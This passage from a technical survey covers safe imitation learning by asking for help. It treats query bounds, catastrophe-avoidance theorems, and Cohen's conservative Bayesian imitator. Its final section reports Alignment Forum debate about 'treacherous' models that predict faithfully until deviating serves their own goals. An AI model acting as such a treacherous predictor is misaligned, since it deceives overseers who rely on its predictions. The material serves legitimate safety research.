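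Their learner decides as it goes whether to ask, by comparing two quantities. The first is the margin, the gap between the predicted probabilities of the most likely action and the runner-up. The second is the largest distance between the current prediction and that of any model that still fits the answers so far. The learner asks when the margin is small compared with this distance. When it does not ask, the action it predicts is most likely is, with high probability, the one the demonstrator would take most often.

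The number of queries depends partly on how often the reference policy visits states where the demonstrator's margin is below some value ε. States reached only through the learner's mistakes do not count. This matters because a driver may know what to do on a familiar road but have no clear preference in a skid.

The rest depends on the eluder dimension, the length of the longest sequence of situations in which, for each situation, some candidate model nearly matches the true one on all the earlier situations but differs noticeably on that one. Exactly, the squared differences on the earlier situations add up to at most β², the new difference exceeds β, and the dimension is the length of the longest such sequence over all β above a chosen scale. For a finite class of models, it is at most the number of models minus one, which is also the limit for KWIK enumeration. For linear functions of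 d features, it is of order d.

If the margin along the reference path is always at least ε, the number of queries is of order H/ε² times the sum, over the H steps, of the eluder dimension multiplied by the regret of the underlying prediction method. With 20 steps, 1,000 candidate models per step and a margin of 0.2, that is about 69 million queries, ignoring constants and logarithms. The total barely grows with the number of episodes, so the query rate goes to zero. Some dependence on the eluder dimension is unavoidable. For the single-step problem, Sekhari and colleagues describe a class of √T models where any learner that makes fewer than √T queries in T rounds has a regret of at least √T on some instance.

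Their reference policy is the main difficulty for a quantilizer. If a person turns left 60% of the time and right 40%, the ideal learner here always turns left. At one step that overstates the probability of turning left by a factor of 1.7, but over 20 such choices, the plan of always turning left gets about 27,000 times its true probability, and every other plan gets none. The learner also stays in control when it asks for help. It takes its own action first and asks for the demonstrator's afterwards, so it can be badly wrong in exactly the states where it knows it is unsure.

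### When one mistake can end the run

All of these bounds assume the learner can make up for a bad step by doing well later. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) drop that assumption in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. They call any irreparable harm a catastrophe, and define the payoff of an action as the probability that it causes no catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened so far. The product of these payoffs is the chance of getting through the whole run without a catastrophe. An agent that survives each step with probability 0.999 has about a 37% chance of surviving a thousand steps.

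Regret is now the demonstrator's product minus the agent's, evaluated on the same sequence of inputs. Plaut and colleagues require the total regret, not just the average per step, to go to zero as the planned length of the run grows. If the extra risk per step falls only as 1/√T, it still adds up to √T over T steps, and catastrophe is nearly certain. They also require the share of steps at which the agent queries to go to zero. A query here does hand over the choice to the demonstrator, whose action is the one that counts. The agent never observes a payoff, because in practice people see only whether a disaster happened, not how probable it was.

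The agent needs some way to carry over what it has learned, and the paper assumes "local generalization". If x is the current input, x′ an earlier one, π(x) the demonstrator's action at x and μ the payoff, then

|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L·‖x − x′‖

for some constant L. In words, doing now what the demonstrator did in a similar situation is almost as safe as doing what the demonstrator would do now.

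Even with this assumption, in the general case, the worst-case regret approaches 1 for any algorithm whose query rate goes to zero. The demonstrator may therefore be certain to survive while the agent is almost certain not to. This holds even if the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1 and the agent knows all of them in advance.

The construction divides the interval from 0 to 1 into many equal sections and picks the safe action in each one independently, so asking in one section gives no information about the others. The wrong action carries no risk at the edges of a section and the most risk in the middle, where local generalization limits it to L divided by twice the number of sections. With more sections, the agent has to guess in more of them, but each wrong guess carries less risk, so the number of sections has to be chosen carefully.

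With a million steps, 1,000 queries, L = 1 and a million sections, the agent guesses wrong about half the time and still survives with a probability of about 88%. With about 32,000 sections, it has asked in at most 3% of them and each wrong guess is roughly 30 times as dangerous, so its chance of survival falls to about 2%. In general, the number of sections must grow faster than the number of queries but more slowly than the number of steps.

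### What makes a falling query rate possible

The construction works because the demonstrator's policy could be almost any pattern of safe actions. Plaut and colleagues get a positive result by assuming that the policy belongs to a known class that is learnable in ordinary online learning, where no mistake is fatal. It is enough for the class to have a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best deterministic learner that has to predict every time. A finite VC dimension is also enough if the inputs are "smooth", meaning that the adversary chooses a distribution over inputs instead of an exact input, and this distribution gives no set of inputs more than 1/σ times its probability under the uniform distribution. Like a quantilizer's bound, this limits a probability ratio, but for situations instead of actions. Smoothness prevents the adversary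 from always picking a speed just inside the gap where the braking driver's threshold might lie.

The algorithm has two parts. The first is a version of Hedge, a standard method that keeps a weight on every policy in a finite list approximating the class. At random steps the agent queries the demonstrator and lowers the weights of the policies that disagreed. At other steps it picks a policy at random according to the weights and uses it to propose an action.

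Before acting on the proposal, the agent compares the current input with a store of past inputs that it found unfamiliar, each recorded with the demonstrator's action. If the nearest stored input with the proposed action is farther away than a threshold r, the agent queries the demonstrator and adds the answer to the store. Otherwise it acts, so it proceeds without asking only if the demonstrator took the same action in a similar situation.

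Hedge limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and the distance check limits the cost of each to L·r, by local generalization. Making r smaller as the planned run gets longer drives the total regret to zero. With n features and T steps, the regret is of order T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the share of steps with a query is of order T^(−1/(4n+2)), apart from logarithms and constants that depend on the class, the inputs and L. For a run of a million steps, the main factors are:

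| Features | Added risk of catastrophe | Share of steps queried | Steps needed to bring the share down to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 10% | a million |
| 3 | 0.14 | 37% | 10¹⁴ |
| 10 | 0.52 | 72% | 10⁴² |

The omitted logarithm alone multiplies the added risk by about 14, which takes the second and third rows above 1, where the bound is uninformative. The computation is also infeasible, because the list of policies could have about 7 × 10¹⁶ entries with one feature and a VC dimension of 3. The theorem shows that an agent can become self-sufficient without becoming dangerous, but it doesn't indicate how many questions a real system would need to ask.

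The result relies heavily on local generalization. If every departure from the demonstrator's action were fatal, the agent would have to avoid every mistake, and Plaut and colleagues prove that this is impossible with a vanishing query rate, even for smooth inputs and a finite VC dimension. The agent doesn't need to know L or which description of the inputs makes the assumption true, provided it can measure distances in that description. Because it never sees payoffs, a single run satisfies the bound for every payoff function that obeys the assumption. The quantilizer's cost bound likewise holds for every cost function that meets its assumptions.

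### Environments that cannot be reset

Comparing the agent and the demonstrator on the same inputs can miss irreversible mistakes. An agent can enter a situation where even the demonstrator would do badly, and from then on it has no regret. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a choice between two doors, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Without help, no learner can tell which is which. If the comparison uses the agent's own states, an agent that picks the wrong door looks optimal afterwards, because nothing it does there changes its reward.

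The 2025 paper therefore compares the agent's total reward with the demonstrator's on a separate run from the same starting point. Local generalization must now also apply to transitions, so copying the demonstrator's action from a nearby state can change the probabilities of the next state only slightly. Plaut and colleagues prove that if an algorithm's total catastrophe regret, in its additive form, is at most R for every admissible payoff function, its reward regret over T steps is at most (T + 1)·R. The proof uses payoff functions that track the probability of ending up in particular sets of states, so an agent with low catastrophe regret under all of them must reach those sets with probabilities close to the demonstrator's.

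A refined version of the algorithm has a reward regret and a number of queries that are both of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). With one feature and a million steps, it makes about 32,000 queries and loses an average of about 3% of the largest possible reward. A learner with a 3% chance of choosing the wrong door at the start and perfect behavior otherwise would have the same average loss. With ten features, the query rate takes 10²² steps to fall to 10%. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly because it needs to know the distances between states perfectly, which amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations. They suggest that starting with recorded demonstrations could cut the number of queries considerably.

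*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) took an earlier approach that uses Bayesian beliefs instead of distances. Its agent can delegate actions to an external advisor, but it also sees rewards, so it is not a pure imitator. It repeatedly draws a hypothesis about the environment from its current beliefs and plans as if that hypothesis were true, while a separate subroutine decides which actions to delegate. This gives a regret bound without resets, even if the environment has traps, which are mistakes the agent can never undo. The analysis covers only finite numbers of hypotheses, states and actions, and the designer has to set the parameters in advance for a given time discount, which is how much less the agent values later rewards.

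Kosoy's agent can outperform its advisor. According to Plaut and colleagues, it approaches the best possible reward if the advisor takes only safe actions and has some chance, however small, of taking the best one. Their own agent can match its demonstrator but is not guaranteed to do better. However, it can handle infinitely many states, whereas the regret bound in delegative reinforcement learning grows in proportion to the number of states.

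### Low regret with an enormous ratio

Suppose a person takes a harmful action once in a billion steps, and an imitator takes it once in a thousand. Losses lie between 0 and 1. Over a million steps, the imitator takes the action about 1,000 times, so its regret is at most about 1,000, or 0.001 per step. This matches a typical no-regret bound of order √T. Yet the imitator is a million times more likely than the person to take the action at each step, and the ratio would be infinite if the person never took it. A quantilizer that uses the imitator as its base, with q = 0.001, would take the action every time if it ranked that action first.

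The regret looks small only because each use of the action adds at most 1 to it. If the action did a million times as much harm as an ordinary error, the regret would be a billion. A ratio bound holds no matter how large the harm is.

The two guarantees can be put side by side. If an imitator M has an expected loss at most η above that of the demonstrator D, for every loss function between 0 and 1, then M(A) ≤ D(A) + η for every set A of actions or plans. The ratio bound is M(A) ≤ C·D(A). The extra η hardly matters for common behavior, but for rare behavior it can be far larger than D(A) itself. Quantilizing then gives

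Q(A) ≤ (D(A) + η)/q.

A catastrophe bound can therefore replace a ratio bound if η is much smaller than q and the designer treats all catastrophes as equally bad, so that the largest possible loss is 1. The bound must also cover the whole plans that the quantilizer draws. To keep the added risk at one in a thousand with q = 0.1, η can be at most one in ten thousand. At the best rate in the table, with one feature, that would take a run of about a trillion steps.

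The distance check holds up better under selection because it caps the risk of catastrophe that each mistake adds at L·r, however often the imitator makes that mistake. Hedge's limit on the number of mistakes helps little once a quantilizer picks out the ones that score well. With one feature, a million steps and L = 1, r is about 0.0001. A quantilizer restricted to actions that pass the check could then choose a mistake at every one of 100 steps and add at most 1% to the risk of catastrophe, with no factor of 1/q. This assumes that the demonstrator could have coped with every state the plan leads to.

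But few actions would pass such a check. In both of Plaut's papers, the demonstrator has a single action for each state, so a second action passes only where the demonstrator did something different in a nearby state. The quantilizer would usually have at most one action to choose from.

Delegative reinforcement learning doesn't need a ratio bound because it assumes that every action the human advisor might ever take is safe. The agent can then take any of those actions, however often, even one the advisor takes once in a million times. A quantilizer is meant for people who occasionally take harmful actions, so it matters how much more often the agent takes those actions than they do.

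## A Bayesian imitator that underestimates the demonstrator's probabilities

Cohen and colleagues designed their imitator to control this ratio directly. It keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of these models gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator queries the demonstrator with the remaining probability.

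The theorems don't assume any limit on how much harm a single step can do, and they don't require resets, even during training. A driving program has resets if it gets a new car after every crash, but a program that answers a software company's sales emails has none, because nobody can restart a relationship with a real client. The environment and the demonstrator may both behave randomly and respond to anything in the history so far.

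### How the imitator chooses an action

The imitator starts with a finite or countable list of models of the demonstrator. Each model is a policy, so it gives every action a probability that depends on the history. A prior gives each model a positive weight, and the weights add up to 1. For example, the list could contain every program that computes a policy in linear time, with more weight on shorter programs. At each step, the imitator does the following:

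1. It calculates each model's posterior weight. This is the prior weight times the probability that the model gave to the demonstrator's past choices, rescaled so that all the weights add up to 1.
2. It ranks the models by posterior weight and keeps a model if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and every model ranked above it. The models it keeps form the top set.
3. It takes each action a with probability M(a), the smallest probability that any model in the top set gives to a.
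4. With the remaining probability, θ = 1 − Σ M(a), it queries. The demonstrator then chooses the action, and the imitator updates the weights.

If D(a) is the demonstrator's probability of action a, the total probability that a happens is M(a) + θ·D(a).

The designer chooses α, a number between 0 and 1. Suppose three models have posterior weights of 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01. With α = 0.05, the top set contains only the first two. The second model has about 9% of the combined weight of itself and the model ranked above it, which is more than α, but the third has only 1% of the combined weight of all three. With α = 0.005, all three models are in the top set. A smaller α makes the imitator more cautious, so it keeps asking the demonstrator for longer. The top set never holds more than 1/α models.

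The imitator updates its weights only when the demonstrator chooses the action, because its own actions are not evidence of what the demonstrator would do. If it counted them, it could reinforce its own mistakes.

### Two models of one person

Suppose a person takes a safe action with probability 0.99 and a harmful one with probability 0.01. The imitator's top set contains the correct model and another model that gives each action a probability of 0.5.

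| | Safe action | Harmful action | Query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct model | 0.99 | 0.01 | – |
| Rival model | 0.5 | 0.5 | – |
| Imitator's own choices | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| Total, after the person answers queries | 0.9851 | 0.0149 | – |

The harmful action happens with probability 0.0149, which is the person's own probability multiplied by 1.49, or by 1 plus the query probability. The excess comes entirely from the queries, because the imitator already takes the harmful action as often as the person would, and the person sometimes takes it when asked. An ordinary Bayesian imitator with equal weights on the two models would average them and take the harmful action with probability 0.255, more than 25 times as often as the person.

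With equal prior weights and α = 0.001, the imitator soon learns which model is right. Each safe answer nearly doubles the odds in favor of the correct model, so eleven in a row remove the rival from the top set. A harmful answer divides those odds by 50, and it takes about six safe answers to offset that. Once the rival is removed, the imitator acts with exactly the person's probabilities and stops asking.

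The scheme can fail if the person's first two answers are both harmful, which happens once in 10,000 runs. The correct model's weight then falls to about 0.0004, and it drops out of the top set. From then on, the imitator takes the harmful action half the time. It never asks again, because only one model remains and there are no other predictions to compare with its own.

### Keeping the correct model in the top set

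Such failures are rare if realizability holds, so that the correct model is on the list. Let w be its prior weight. Theorem 2 of the paper is then

P(the correct model is in the top set at every step) ≥ 1 − α/w.

In the example, α/w is 0.001/0.5, so the correct model leaves the top set in at most one run in 500.

The proof tracks the inverse of the correct model's posterior weight, which starts at 1/w. This inverse stays the same while the imitator acts alone. When the demonstrator answers a query, it may go up or down, but it cannot rise in expectation. A quantity that is never negative and never rises in expectation has at most a 1/k chance of ever reaching k times its starting value. The correct model can leave the top set only if its weight falls to α or below, which requires the inverse to grow by a factor of at least w/α. The chance of that is at most α/w.

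*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) shows that the bound on the posterior weight behind this result cannot be improved in general. In its example, the correct model gives the first observation a small probability δ, while a rival gives it probability 1. If that observation occurs, the correct model keeps only about δ of its weight. The two models agree about everything afterwards, so no later evidence can restore the lost weight.

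The designer therefore has to make α/w small compared with the risks that matter. If the demonstrator has a one-in-a-million chance of taking an action, a 1% chance of losing the correct model is a much larger danger. Cohen and colleagues recommend setting α a few orders of magnitude below w, but they have no general method for estimating w, and the choice of prior is open to dispute.

### How quickly the queries taper off

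An imitator that queried at every step would copy the demonstrator perfectly and save no work. Theorem 1 rules this out by bounding the expected sum of the cubed query probabilities over an infinite run:

E[ Σ θ³ ] ≤ s, where s = |A|·α⁻³·(24/w + 12)

and |A| is the number of actions. Because the sum is finite, the query probability has to approach zero. The number of queries can still grow forever. For example, a query probability of t^(−0.4) at step t satisfies a bound of this kind, and after a million steps it has fallen to 0.4%, but the imitator has asked about 6,600 questions by then and will never stop entirely.

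The factor α⁻³ comes from how the proof isolates individual models. The posterior-weighted average of the top n models converges to the truth, with a total squared error of at most 6/w + 3 in ordinary sequence prediction. The proof finds the nth model's error by comparing this average with that of the top n − 1 models. The nth model may contribute as little as a fraction α of the average, so its error may be about 1/α times as large, or 1/α² times when squared. Summing over up to 1/α models gives the third factor of 1/α. The query probability θ is cubed instead of squared because the imitator gets evidence only when it asks, which happens with probability θ.

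Theorem 3 covers how closely the imitator's own choices match the demonstrator's. If the correct model stays in the top set, the shortfalls D(a) − M(a) are never negative, and together they add up to θ. The query probability is therefore exactly the total gap between the imitator's own choices and the demonstrator's. This gives

E[ Σ ( Σ |M(a) − D(a)| )³ ] ≤ s/(1 − α/w),

where the inner sum is over actions, the outer sum is over steps, and the expectation covers only runs in which the correct model is never lost.

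These bounds are enormous even for easy problems. With two actions, w = 0.1 and α = 0.001, s is about 5 × 10¹¹. The cube of a probability is at most 1, so the query bound adds no information until the imitator has taken about 500 billion steps, or 16,000 years at one step per second.

Because α has to be smaller than w, the bound grows at least as fast as 1/w⁴, and halving w while keeping α/w fixed multiplies it by about 16. Cohen and colleagues call this a weakness and don't know whether a better rate is possible. They suggest letting the demonstrator take the first N steps and treating the posterior at that point as a new prior. If half of the models confidently predict one action and half predict another, a single answer nearly doubles the correct model's weight, and repeated splits make that weight grow exponentially. But if each rival disagrees with the correct model at only one step,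 each answer removes only one rival, which is also why KWIK enumeration is slow.

### The simulated travel agency

The paper's small simulation shows how far typical behavior can be from these bounds. A travel agent recommends restaurants for three clients by choosing yes or no for each of four features: many vegetarian options, a Michelin star, unfamiliar local specialties and a photogenic setting. For each client, the agent says yes to each feature with a fixed probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1. With three possible values for each of the 12 probabilities, there are 3¹² = 531,441 models, one of which is correct.

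A client quits when some other set of four probabilities fits the recommendations more than 100 times better than the client's own. This happens immediately if a client who always requires a Michelin star gets a restaurant without one. The imitator cannot make that mistake while the correct model is in the top set, because the correct model gives every restaurant without a star a probability of 0, so the minimum over the top set is also 0.

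Cohen and colleagues set α to 10⁻¹⁴ and ran the simulation 20 times for 32,768 steps each, and no client quit. The imitator needed 486.75 ± 52.63 queries per run, about 1.5% of all steps. In most steps no client needs a restaurant and all the models agree, so the imitator queried the demonstrator on roughly 4% of the recommendations.

Such a small α makes the imitator very cautious. After 1,000 steps of one run, the leading model gave one combination of features a probability of 0.22 for the second client. The imitator gave it only 0.11, because the top set still contained another model with about one four-millionth of the leading model's weight.

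With equal prior weights and 17 possible actions, one of which is to make no recommendation, Theorem 1 bounds the expected sum of cubed query probabilities at 2 × 10⁵⁰. The true expected sum is at most about 487, the average number of queries, because the cube of a probability is never larger than the probability.

A rough calculation explains why the imitator needed so few queries. Each yes-or-no answer doubles or halves the odds between a probability of 1/3 and one of 2/3, and on average the odds in favor of the correct value double every three answers. Reaching odds of 10¹⁴ to 1 takes about 46 doublings, or 140 answers per client. The total for three clients is 420, not far below the observed number. In this example, the number of queries grows with the logarithm of 1/α, rather than the cube of 1/α, because the models keep making different predictions. The theorem also has to cover rivals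 that agree with the correct model nearly all the time.

The simulation is weaker evidence about safety. Its list of models contains the true demonstrator by design. The 20 runs without a loss show, with 95% confidence, only that the chance of losing a client is below about 14% per run. Theorem 2 gives a much stronger assurance that the correct model won't be lost, since it bounds the chance of that at about one in 190 million.

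### How the queries compound

While the correct model is in the top set, its prediction is one of those over which the imitator takes the minimum. It follows that

M(a) ≤ D(a) for every action a.

Adding the actions that the demonstrator takes in response to queries gives

M(a) + θ·D(a) ≤ (1 + θ)·D(a).

The first inequality is a ratio bound with C = 1 for the actions the imitator picks itself. The second is a ratio bound with C = 1 + θ for everything that happens, and it tightens as the imitator asks less often.

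To extend the bound to whole histories, Cohen and colleagues also assume fairness, which means that neither the environment nor the demonstrator reacts to who chose the earlier actions. A client who replies differently after learning that a program wrote an email violates fairness. A demonstrator who becomes careless after too many questions also violates it, because their choices then depend on how often the imitator asked.

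In a fair setting, the environment responds to an action in the same way whoever chose it, so only the action probabilities can change the ratio. Each step multiplies it by at most 1 + θ. Since 1 + θ is at most e^θ, a sequence whose query probabilities add up to K is at most e^K times as likely with the imitator as with the demonstrator alone:

| Sum of query probabilities along the sequence | Largest possible ratio |
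|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 |
| 1 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 148 |
| 10 | about 22,000 |

Suppose the rival in the two-model example stays in the top set for ten steps. A sequence of ten harmful actions then becomes 1.49¹⁰, or about 54, times as likely as it would be for the person alone. A sequence with one harmful action and nine safe ones becomes only 1.42 times as likely, because each safe action becomes slightly less likely. The full factor applies only to sequences in which nearly every action is one whose probability is overstated.

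Over a whole lifetime, the factor can become too large to be useful. In the travel agency, the query probabilities add up to about 487 in an average run, so the guaranteed factor for all 32,768 steps is between 10¹⁴⁶ and 10²¹¹. Most of it comes from the early steps, when the imitator is still learning. A short sequence that starts after most of the learning can have a factor close to 1.

Theorem 4 averages the logarithm of this ratio over the imitator's behavior, which gives the KL divergence from imitator to demonstrator. Each step contributes at most log(1 + θ), which is no more than θ, so apart from a correction for the chance of losing the correct model, the total is at most the expected number of queries. For a given sum of cubed query probabilities, their ordinary sum is largest when all of them are equal. If the cubes add up to s over t steps, each probability is then (s/t)^(1/3),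 and their sum is s^(1/3)·t^(2/3). The full theorem is

KL after t steps ≤ s^(1/3)·t^(2/3)/(1 − α/w)² − log(1 − α/w).

Both distributions are conditional on the correct model staying in the top set. The bound grows more slowly than t, so the divergence per step goes to zero. But the divergence is an average, so it can be small even when the ratio for a rare action is large.

The bound is also very loose. In the example with a harmful action, one step contributes about 0.001 to the divergence, while the proof allows for 0.49. With two actions, w = 0.1 and α = 0.001, the bound is roughly 8,100·t^(2/3). Until t passes a trillion, assuming θ = 1 at every step gives a tighter bound.

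### Events the demonstrator would rarely cause

Theorem 5 deals with rare events directly. Cohen and colleagues argue that a learner for the real world should not assume a fixed limit on how bad an outcome can be. People accept a one-in-ten chance of some bad outcomes, but they keep devastating ones very unlikely. A rise in probability from one in a billion to 1% should therefore worry us much more than a rise from 1% to 2%, although both add about one percentage point. If the demonstrator would never cause an event, there may be an extremely good reason.

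Let B be any event in the first t steps, such as a car crash, and let p be its probability if the demonstrator acts throughout. With the imitator running, the probability that B happens and the correct model never leaves the top set is at most

(t²·s/27) / ( log z − log log(1 + z) )³, where z = (t²·s/(27p))^(1/3).

This bound goes to zero as p does, so a sufficiently unlikely event stays unlikely. But the bound shrinks only as the inverse cube of log(1/p). When p is extremely small, squaring p makes the bound about eight times smaller.

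The theorem guarantees little in practice, even in the easy case above, with two actions, w = 0.1 and α = 0.001. For a single step, the bound is below 1 only if p is less than about e^(−7,958), or one in 10^3,456. To guarantee that the event has at most a 1% probability under the imitator, p would have to be below about e^(−36,900). These exponents grow as t^(2/3), so for 1,000 steps they are 100 times as large.

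The inequality for single actions gives a far tighter bound. If the demonstrator would cause the event in this one step with probability one in a million, the imitator would cause it with probability at most two in a million, since 1 + θ cannot exceed 2. Both results cover only runs in which the correct model stays in the top set, so the difference between them comes entirely from the proof of Theorem 5.

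That proof requires a bound on querying in runs where B occurs, but Theorem 1 bounds only the average over all runs. B might happen mainly in runs where the imitator asks far more often than expected. If x is the probability of B under the imitator, the cubed query probabilities could average as much as s/x in runs where B occurs. Substituting this into the compounding factor gives x ≤ p·exp((t²·s/x)^(1/3)), and solving for x gives the theorem. In the paper's informal summary, the sum of the query probabilities grows as t², but in the formal proof it grows as t^(2/3), and cubing that gives the t² in the theorem.

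### Why the inequality for single actions is more useful

The bound M(a) ≤ D(a) does not depend on s. It holds at every step as long as the correct model is in the top set. The imitator also calculates θ from its own models before each step, so a designer can multiply the factors 1 + θ as a run proceeds and see how large the ratio could have become, without waiting for the worst-case bound on queries to become informative.

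The probability that the imitator produces a whole sequence of actions without asking is a product of factors M(a), each at most the matching D(a), so it is at most the demonstrator's probability for that sequence, however long the sequence is. The correct model needs to be in the top set only at the beginning, because the posterior weights do not change while the imitator acts without asking. The imitator's probabilities therefore form a sub-distribution over whole plans with C = 1, which is what a quantilizer needs, although the imitator may have to ask before it completes a plan.

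The minimum rule is also more selective than the repair for KWIK learners, which subtracts ε from every estimate. The Bayesian imitator keeps the full probability of a rare action if all the models in the top set agree on that probability. It underestimates an action's probability only to the extent that some model in the top set gives the action less probability than the demonstrator does.

The drawback is that the Bayesian imitator depends on its prior and its list of models. Counting the demonstrator's choices needs no such list, but it takes millions of demonstrations to allow a one-in-a-million action. The Bayesian imitator can allow such an action after very few queries if its models already assign it similar probabilities, but it should do so only if one of those models is right.

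### Later work on the guarantee

In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) use the same inequality to restrain agents that maximize a reward. They describe the 2022 imitator as the only agent that asks for help and provably satisfies M(a) ≤ D(a) with high probability. They repeat the original query bound without improving it, and they call it an open question how to approximate the imitator with a practical amount of computation. Combining several trained models might help, but they are reluctant to rely on this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover all the relevant possibilities.

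Bengio and colleagues use the top set to predict harm. Their guardrail finds the highest probability of harm that any theory in the top set assigns to an action, and rejects the action if that probability exceeds a limit. By the argument behind Theorem 2, this highest estimate is at least the true probability of harm at every step, except with probability α/w. They note that approximating the top set is much harder than approximating the posterior, so the minimum rule is probably harder to scale than ordinary Bayesian prediction.

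They also tested how loose the guarantee is, using a game with ten options. Each option's average reward depends on ten unknown bits, which makes 1,024 equally likely theories. Any reward above a threshold counts as harm and ends the episode. The theorem guarantees that the highest estimate is high enough in at least a fraction 1 − 1,024α of cases, so it guarantees nothing unless α is below about 0.001.

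With α close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action. With a large α, the harm estimates were high enough far more often than the theorem guarantees, but this was because of the less dangerous actions. For actions with a true harm probability of 0.5, the estimates were usually too low. Similarly, an imitator with a large α could produce minimum probabilities that are low enough for most actions but too high for the ones that matter.

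Bengio and colleagues get better results when the observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution. The posterior then converges to the correct theory. After some finite number of observations, the theory with the largest product of posterior weight and predicted harm is enough on its own to give a safe estimate of harm. The result doesn't specify how many observations are needed, and the situations an imitator faces are not independent draws.

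Without realizability, the posterior may never settle. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a learner that observes flips of a fair coin but considers only two theories, that the coin is biased towards heads or that it is equally biased towards tails. The posterior weight shifts from almost entirely on one theory to almost entirely on the other, and back, infinitely many times.

The conservative imitator would behave differently here, and in one respect worse. Suppose a person chooses evenly between two actions, but one model gives the first action a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.1. With α = 0.001, the imitator at first takes each action itself with probability 0.1 and asks 80% of the time. Once the person has chosen one action four more times than the other, which takes 16 queries on average, one model leaves the top set. The imitator then takes one action 90% of the time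 and never asks again. A plan that repeats this action 20 times is now about 127,000 times as likely under the imitator as under the person, and the query probability, which is zero, doesn't reveal the error.

Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a model of a real demonstrator will never be exactly right. They consider it plausible that if the best approximation on the list rarely produces certain bad events, the imitator will rarely produce them either, but they do not prove this. The example with two actions shows that such a result would need further conditions, because both models in it are equally good approximations and each greatly overstates the probability of some plans.

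Other researchers have weakened the realizability assumption, but for different kinds of guarantee. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) studies imitators that learn how valuable each action is to the demonstrator. The learner's class only has to contain a substitute for the demonstrator's true values that preserves the comparisons between actions the algorithm relies on. The algorithm then needs no more data than it would with the true values. But you can't work out how often the demonstrator takes each action from knowing which of two actions is better.

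*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) also studies imitation when none of the learner's models is exactly right, and measures error by the Hellinger distance between probability distributions. A small Hellinger distance does not limit the ratio of the imitator's probability to the demonstrator's either. If an imitator gives a probability of 0.01 to an action that the demonstrator never takes and otherwise copies the demonstrator, the squared distance is only about 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the ratio for that action is infinite.

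A version of M(a) ≤ D(a) for imperfect models would have to limit how far the best available model overstates the probability of any action, including the rarest ones. Bengio and colleagues suggest that bounds based on partial explanations of the data might remove the need for one fully correct model, but leave this open.

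## Objections to the Bayesian guarantee: priors, query counts and waiting

Cohen announced the Bayesian imitator on the Alignment Forum in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (Cohen, 2021). The inner alignment problem is that a search for a model that predicts well may find one with goals of its own. Such a "treacherous" model predicts correctly until a wrong prediction would serve its goal. While the correct model is in the top set, a treacherous one can't make the imitator itself choose any action with higher probability than the demonstrator would; it can only force the imitator to query the demonstrator. Most of the discussion under the post is about how many queries such models could force and whether querying is safe.

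### One query for every wrong model

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, opened with a case where the demonstrator is deterministic. There are N models with equal weight, one of them correct, and N decisions. At each decision exactly one model disagrees with all the others, and each model dissents once. The dissenter is wrong at every decision except one, which nobody can identify in advance. At that decision, the dissenter is the correct model and all the others propose the same catastrophic action. The split is N − 1 to one every time, so the learner has to keep asking. KWIK enumeration is slow for the same reason.

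Cohen accepted the conclusion but pointed out that the decisions are not quite alike, because each answer removes a model. The queries can stop once the correct model's prediction has differed from the rest, since the demonstrator's answer then removes all the other models. If this happens at a random point, 1,000 models take about 500 queries on average and 999 at most. Both the average and the maximum grow in proportion to one over the correct model's prior weight. Christiano guessed that for a model of a real person this weight is below 2 to the power −10¹⁴, which has about 30 trillion zeros after the decimal point.

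Cohen replied that real data would rarely remove models one at a time. If the first observation is a paragraph of text, at least half of the models that started with more weight than the truth would have predicted something else. As long as observations keep removing models at this rate, the number of queries grows only with the logarithm of one over the truth's prior weight. Even that logarithm is 10¹⁴ in Christiano's estimate, so halving the remaining weight with each answer could take 100 trillion answers. Cohen's argument therefore holds only if answers are much more informative than this, or if the remaining models mostly agree with the truth and so cause no queries.

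This phase ends when every surviving model can predict the person and they differ only in when they will deviate. Cohen argued that what matters from then on is the correct model's weight relative to the treacherous models, not its original weight. One answer is enough to expose a single treacherous model, however much weight it has, but a large number of them could require many queries. Christiano accepted that the number of queries would grow slowly for a while, but he wanted this included in the theorem if safety in practice depends on it. Cohen agreed, though he suspected that a formal version might just restate his argument as an assumption.

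### Kosoy's rule for deterministic demonstrators

Vanessa Kosoy, who developed delegative reinforcement learning, proposed an algorithm with an explicit query count. It assumes two possible actions, 0 and 1, and deterministic hypotheses. The true hypothesis has a prior weight of at least δ, so the learner discards every hypothesis below δ at the start. All harmful hypotheses together weigh at most ε. At each step the learner does the following:

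1. It adds up the prior weight of the surviving hypotheses that predict 0, and of those that predict 1.
2. If one side leads by more than ε, or the other side has no weight left, it takes the leading action.
3. Otherwise it asks the demonstrator and removes the hypotheses that were wrong.

If one side leads by more than ε, it would still lead with every harmful hypothesis removed, so those hypotheses cannot have decided the outcome. The learner asks only when the two sides are nearly equal, so each answer removes about half of the remaining weight. After about log₂(1/ε) queries, the remaining weight is close to ε. From then on, each query removes at least one hypothesis of weight δ or more, so there can be roughly ε/δ more queries. The total is of order log(1/ε) + ε/δ.

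With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.0001, this is about 7 + 100 queries. Plain enumeration could take 9,999, because up to 10,000 hypotheses can have a weight of 0.0001. Christiano expected that the method would extend to demonstrators who act partly at random, with a count of order (ε/δ)², since treacherous models could then hide in small shifts of probability. Ignoring constants, the numbers for ε = 0.01 are:

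| Lower limit δ on the truth's weight | Queries, deterministic demonstrator | Queries, random demonstrator (conjectured) |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | about 107 | 10⁴ |
| 10⁻⁶ | about 10,000 | 10⁸ |
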